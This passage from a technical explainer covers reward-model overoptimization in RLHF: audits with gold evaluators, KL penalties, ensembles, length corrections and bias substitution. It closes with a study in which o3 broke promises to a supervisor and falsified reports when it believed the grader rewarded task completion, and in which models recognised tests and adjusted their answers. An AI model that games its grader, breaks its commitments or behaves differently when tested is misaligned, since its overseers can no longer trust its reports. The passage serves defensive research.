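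The developer should therefore continue the trial run's gold comparisons through the full run and plot them next to the training reward. For example, the developer could run 300 comparisons every 50 steps on prompts that the policy doesn't train on. The margin of error on each win rate would be nearly 6 points, so a fall from 62% to 59% may be chance. Two or three lower results in a row are a better reason to stop the run.

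The developer then keeps the checkpoint with the highest gold rating. That rating will probably be a little too high, because the highest of many noisy measurements is usually high partly by luck. Measuring the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts corrects for this.

The same answers can provide simple warning signs, such as average length, the share of repeated lines and the share of answers with the most common opening. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) recommend tracking at least length, expressed confidence and flattery.

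Someone should also read the answers, ideally ten or twenty side by side, which would make a shared opening line obvious. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends checking the final system with held-out human judgments, adversarial prompts and safety tests, however high its reward.

### KL penalties

A KL penalty keeps the policy near the kind of responses the scorer was trained on, but it may work no better than stopping training early. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty in PPO, the gold rating depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. At the same distance, the scorer gave higher scores to policies trained with a penalty, but their gold ratings were no better. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. In NVIDIA's run with the 7B scorer, a KL penalty alone didn't prevent collapse.

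A penalty can also be too strong. In DPO, the coefficient β sets the penalty's strength (it is unrelated to the β in Gao and colleagues' curves). In the sweep by Raychev and colleagues, gold ratings generally rose as β fell from 0.1 to 0.002, although 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01.

These runs were probably still on the rising part of the curve. With β at 0.1, the policy had hardly moved. Its estimated divergence at its best logged checkpoint was 0.06, compared with 0.89 for β at 0.002. The judge's ratings rose with the gold ratings, so the weaker penalty was letting the policy learn. A longer run might have passed its peak, and the gold evaluator may have missed some exploits. A developer should therefore try several penalties and choose between them by gold rating.

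### Several scorers instead of one

If different scorers make different mistakes, a response that one scores too highly may not get an inflated score from the rest. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested this idea in a setup like Gao and colleagues'. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) describes three ways to combine the scores: averaging them, taking the lowest, or weighting by how much the scorers disagree.

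Suppose three scorers give a padded answer about eggs 3.0, 0.4 and 0.2, and a plain one 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0. The padded answer has the higher average, 1.2 to 1.1, but the lower minimum, 0.2 to 1.0. If all three scorers overrate padding, though, no rule for combining their scores will help.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how much shared errors matter. If each scorer's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of J scorers has an error variance of

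σ² [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J].

With five scorers whose errors are unrelated, the typical error shrinks by 55%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it shrinks by only 23%, and adding more scorers can't shrink it by more than 29%. Afrin and Shihab also proved that the scores alone can't reveal the shared part of the error, so scorers that agree closely may all be right or all be wrong in the same way.

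*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly concludes that ensembles approach the best possible result as they grow, but only if their members' errors have no common bias.

Using different model families doesn't guarantee that errors will differ enough. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a 4B Qwen3 policy on the average judgment of four models, one each from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward was smoother than with a single judge, but it kept rising after GSM8K accuracy started to fall. These judges were general language models answering a yes-or-no question, and trained reward models might be harder to exploit.

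Earlier tests were more favourable to ensembles. Afrin and Shihab reviewed these tests and concluded that ensembles often reduce overoptimization without eliminating it, and work best when the members already differ before reward training. Five scorers from different base models should therefore help more than five fine-tuned copies of one base model. Five 1B scorers take as much compute to run as one 5B scorer, so a developer should compare the ensemble with a single larger scorer.

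Weight averaging merges several scorers into one network, which avoids the extra compute of running each one. The scorers have to start from the same base model, which makes shared errors more likely. Evidence that merging reduces exploitation is mixed. *UMM-RM* (2025) reports less reward hacking with a merged scorer, as judged by a 13B gold evaluator. But in *Alignment Tampering* (2026), an unwanted bias grew faster during PPO with a weight-averaged scorer than with two other designs meant to resist exploitation.

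### Correcting the score for length

The simplest correction subtracts a penalty from the score for every token. Lamparth and colleagues tried this while training a 3B Llama policy with GRPO and Skywork's 8B Llama scorer. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens and ran each setting four times.

| Measure | No penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
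| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The length penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy became more confident and much less accurate, and its stated confidence became a worse predictor of whether it was right. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who checked only that test and answer length would have missed the damage. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the change. The policy may have dropped hedging because it adds words and scorers already rate hedged answers lower.

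Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution. They proved that no test on a fixed set of responses can distinguish it from a real fix, because the difference appears only in what the trained policy writes. None of 30 published works on correcting preference-learning biases reported enough evidence to rule out bias substitution.

Better-designed corrections look more promising. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, rescaling the reward within each group kept Qwen3-8B's answers at 1,178 tokens, almost exactly their original length, while the model's ArenaHard score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. The answers' confidence and factual accuracy would also be worth checking.

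Fein and colleagues instead edited the scorer's hidden state. They averaged the hidden states of padded correct answers, did the same for concise ones, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents length. They then removed that direction from the hidden state before computing the score. If length were the third number in the earlier three-number example, the hidden state (0.8, −0.5, 1.2) would become (0.8, −0.5, 0), and the score would fall from 1.9 to 1.3.

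In best-of-64 selection, this reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt from 0.10 to 0.04, and raised the length-controlled win rate for four of the five scorers. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The same approach failed for flattery, because removing the agreement direction also made scorers less likely to favor answers that agreed with users who were right.

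A correction can also look successful because the developer measured the wrong correlation. Lamparth and colleagues tested an earlier method that estimates how score varies with length across many prompts and subtracts the trend. The correlation between score and length across all prompts fell from 0.32 to 0.04, but among answers to the same prompt, all four newer scorers ended up favouring shorter ones. The correlation within each prompt is the one to check, because best-of-n and GRPO compare answers to the same prompt.

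### Fresh preference pairs

New labels on the current policy's responses address the cause of the problem, because they teach the scorer about the responses it now has to judge. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit. Suppose the policy covers a distance d in k equal rounds, with a new scorer for each. Each round then contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

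The extra rounds add βd log k. With the earlier values of β = 0.4 and d = 2.7, two rounds add 0.75 to the gain of 1.09, and four rounds add 1.5.

The formula assumes that every new scorer is as good as the first and that the distances add up, so it can't hold for many rounds. In Wolf and colleagues' simulations, more rounds did help, as the formula predicts, but the gains weren't steady, and most of them came in the first three rounds. Overoptimization shrank from round to round but never disappeared. Restarting the policy from its original version in each round was the most robust choice, though it left the policy less room to improve.

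### A larger judge for audits

A developer who lacks the compute to use a large scorer throughout training can usually still use one for periodic checks. Auditing 300 comparisons every 50 steps of an 800-step run takes 4,800 comparisons, whereas the scorer in the earlier budget example rates about 820,000 responses. At the response lengths in that example, a 72B verdict model that judges each pair in both orders would use less than a fifth of the compute that an 8B scorer uses in the run.

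The audit needs enough comparisons and a judge with different weaknesses. Raychev and colleagues had a 235B Qwen3 model check their gold evaluator's ranking. It preferred the stories from the policy trained with a verdict model in 17 of 40 comparisons in one setting and 25 of 40 in the other. The margin of error on 40 comparisons is about 15 points, so neither result shows a clear preference. The auditor also came from the same family as the judges and the gold evaluator. A judge from another family, checked against some human comparisons, would give stronger evidence.

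### When the policy is more capable than the scorer

These checks only work if some evaluator can recognise the better answer. A small scorer may be unable to tell a correct proof from a convincing wrong one, in which case a policy trained with it gets the same reward for either. For now, a larger judge can tell them apart. If policies become more capable than every available judge, including people, a developer would have no gold rating to plot.

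The evidence on whether stronger policies exploit a weak scorer more is mixed. Gao and colleagues' 6B policy was 500 times larger than the 12-million-parameter scorer used to train it, yet the gap between its score and its gold rating was about the same as for the 1.2B policy. But in Raychev and colleagues' runs with a 4B reasoning judge, the 8B policy's gold rating started to fall much sooner than the 4B policy's. Gao and colleagues also warn that their policies weren't capable enough to manipulate a scorer deliberately, and that their curves may not hold for policies that are.

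### Policies that learn to please the grader

A policy can earn a high reward by learning what its developers want or by learning to infer what its grader rewards. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart.

The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described company leaders who want honesty and a grader that rewards finishing the task. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Each copy then took a coding test in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and could finish the task only by breaking the promise.

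They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version's honesty depended far more on what it expected the grader to reward. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern. Tests of harmless coding style choices did too, with later versions increasingly following the grader's preferences over those of users or company leaders. When the documents described a conflict between users and leaders instead, the results changed comparatively little during training, so the model wasn't simply becoming more responsive to the documents.

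Training a model to cheat increased its shift towards the grader's preferred coding style. The average shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

These results are only indirect evidence about small scorers. The models were large reasoning models, and a 1B policy may not be able to reason about its grader at all. The grader in the documents was an automated code checker, not a reward model trained on preferences. Coding tasks also contain clear signs of what the grader checks, such as unit tests, whereas a chat prompt gives few clues about the scorer.

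This behaviour probably depends on the policy's ability to model the grader, so a small scorer offers no protection if the policy is large. A scorer that makes more errors also gives such a policy more cases where the answer that scores well isn't the one that helps the user. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognise a test and adjust their answers to it. A developer training a capable policy should therefore include audit prompts that look like ordinary use and give no hint of grading.
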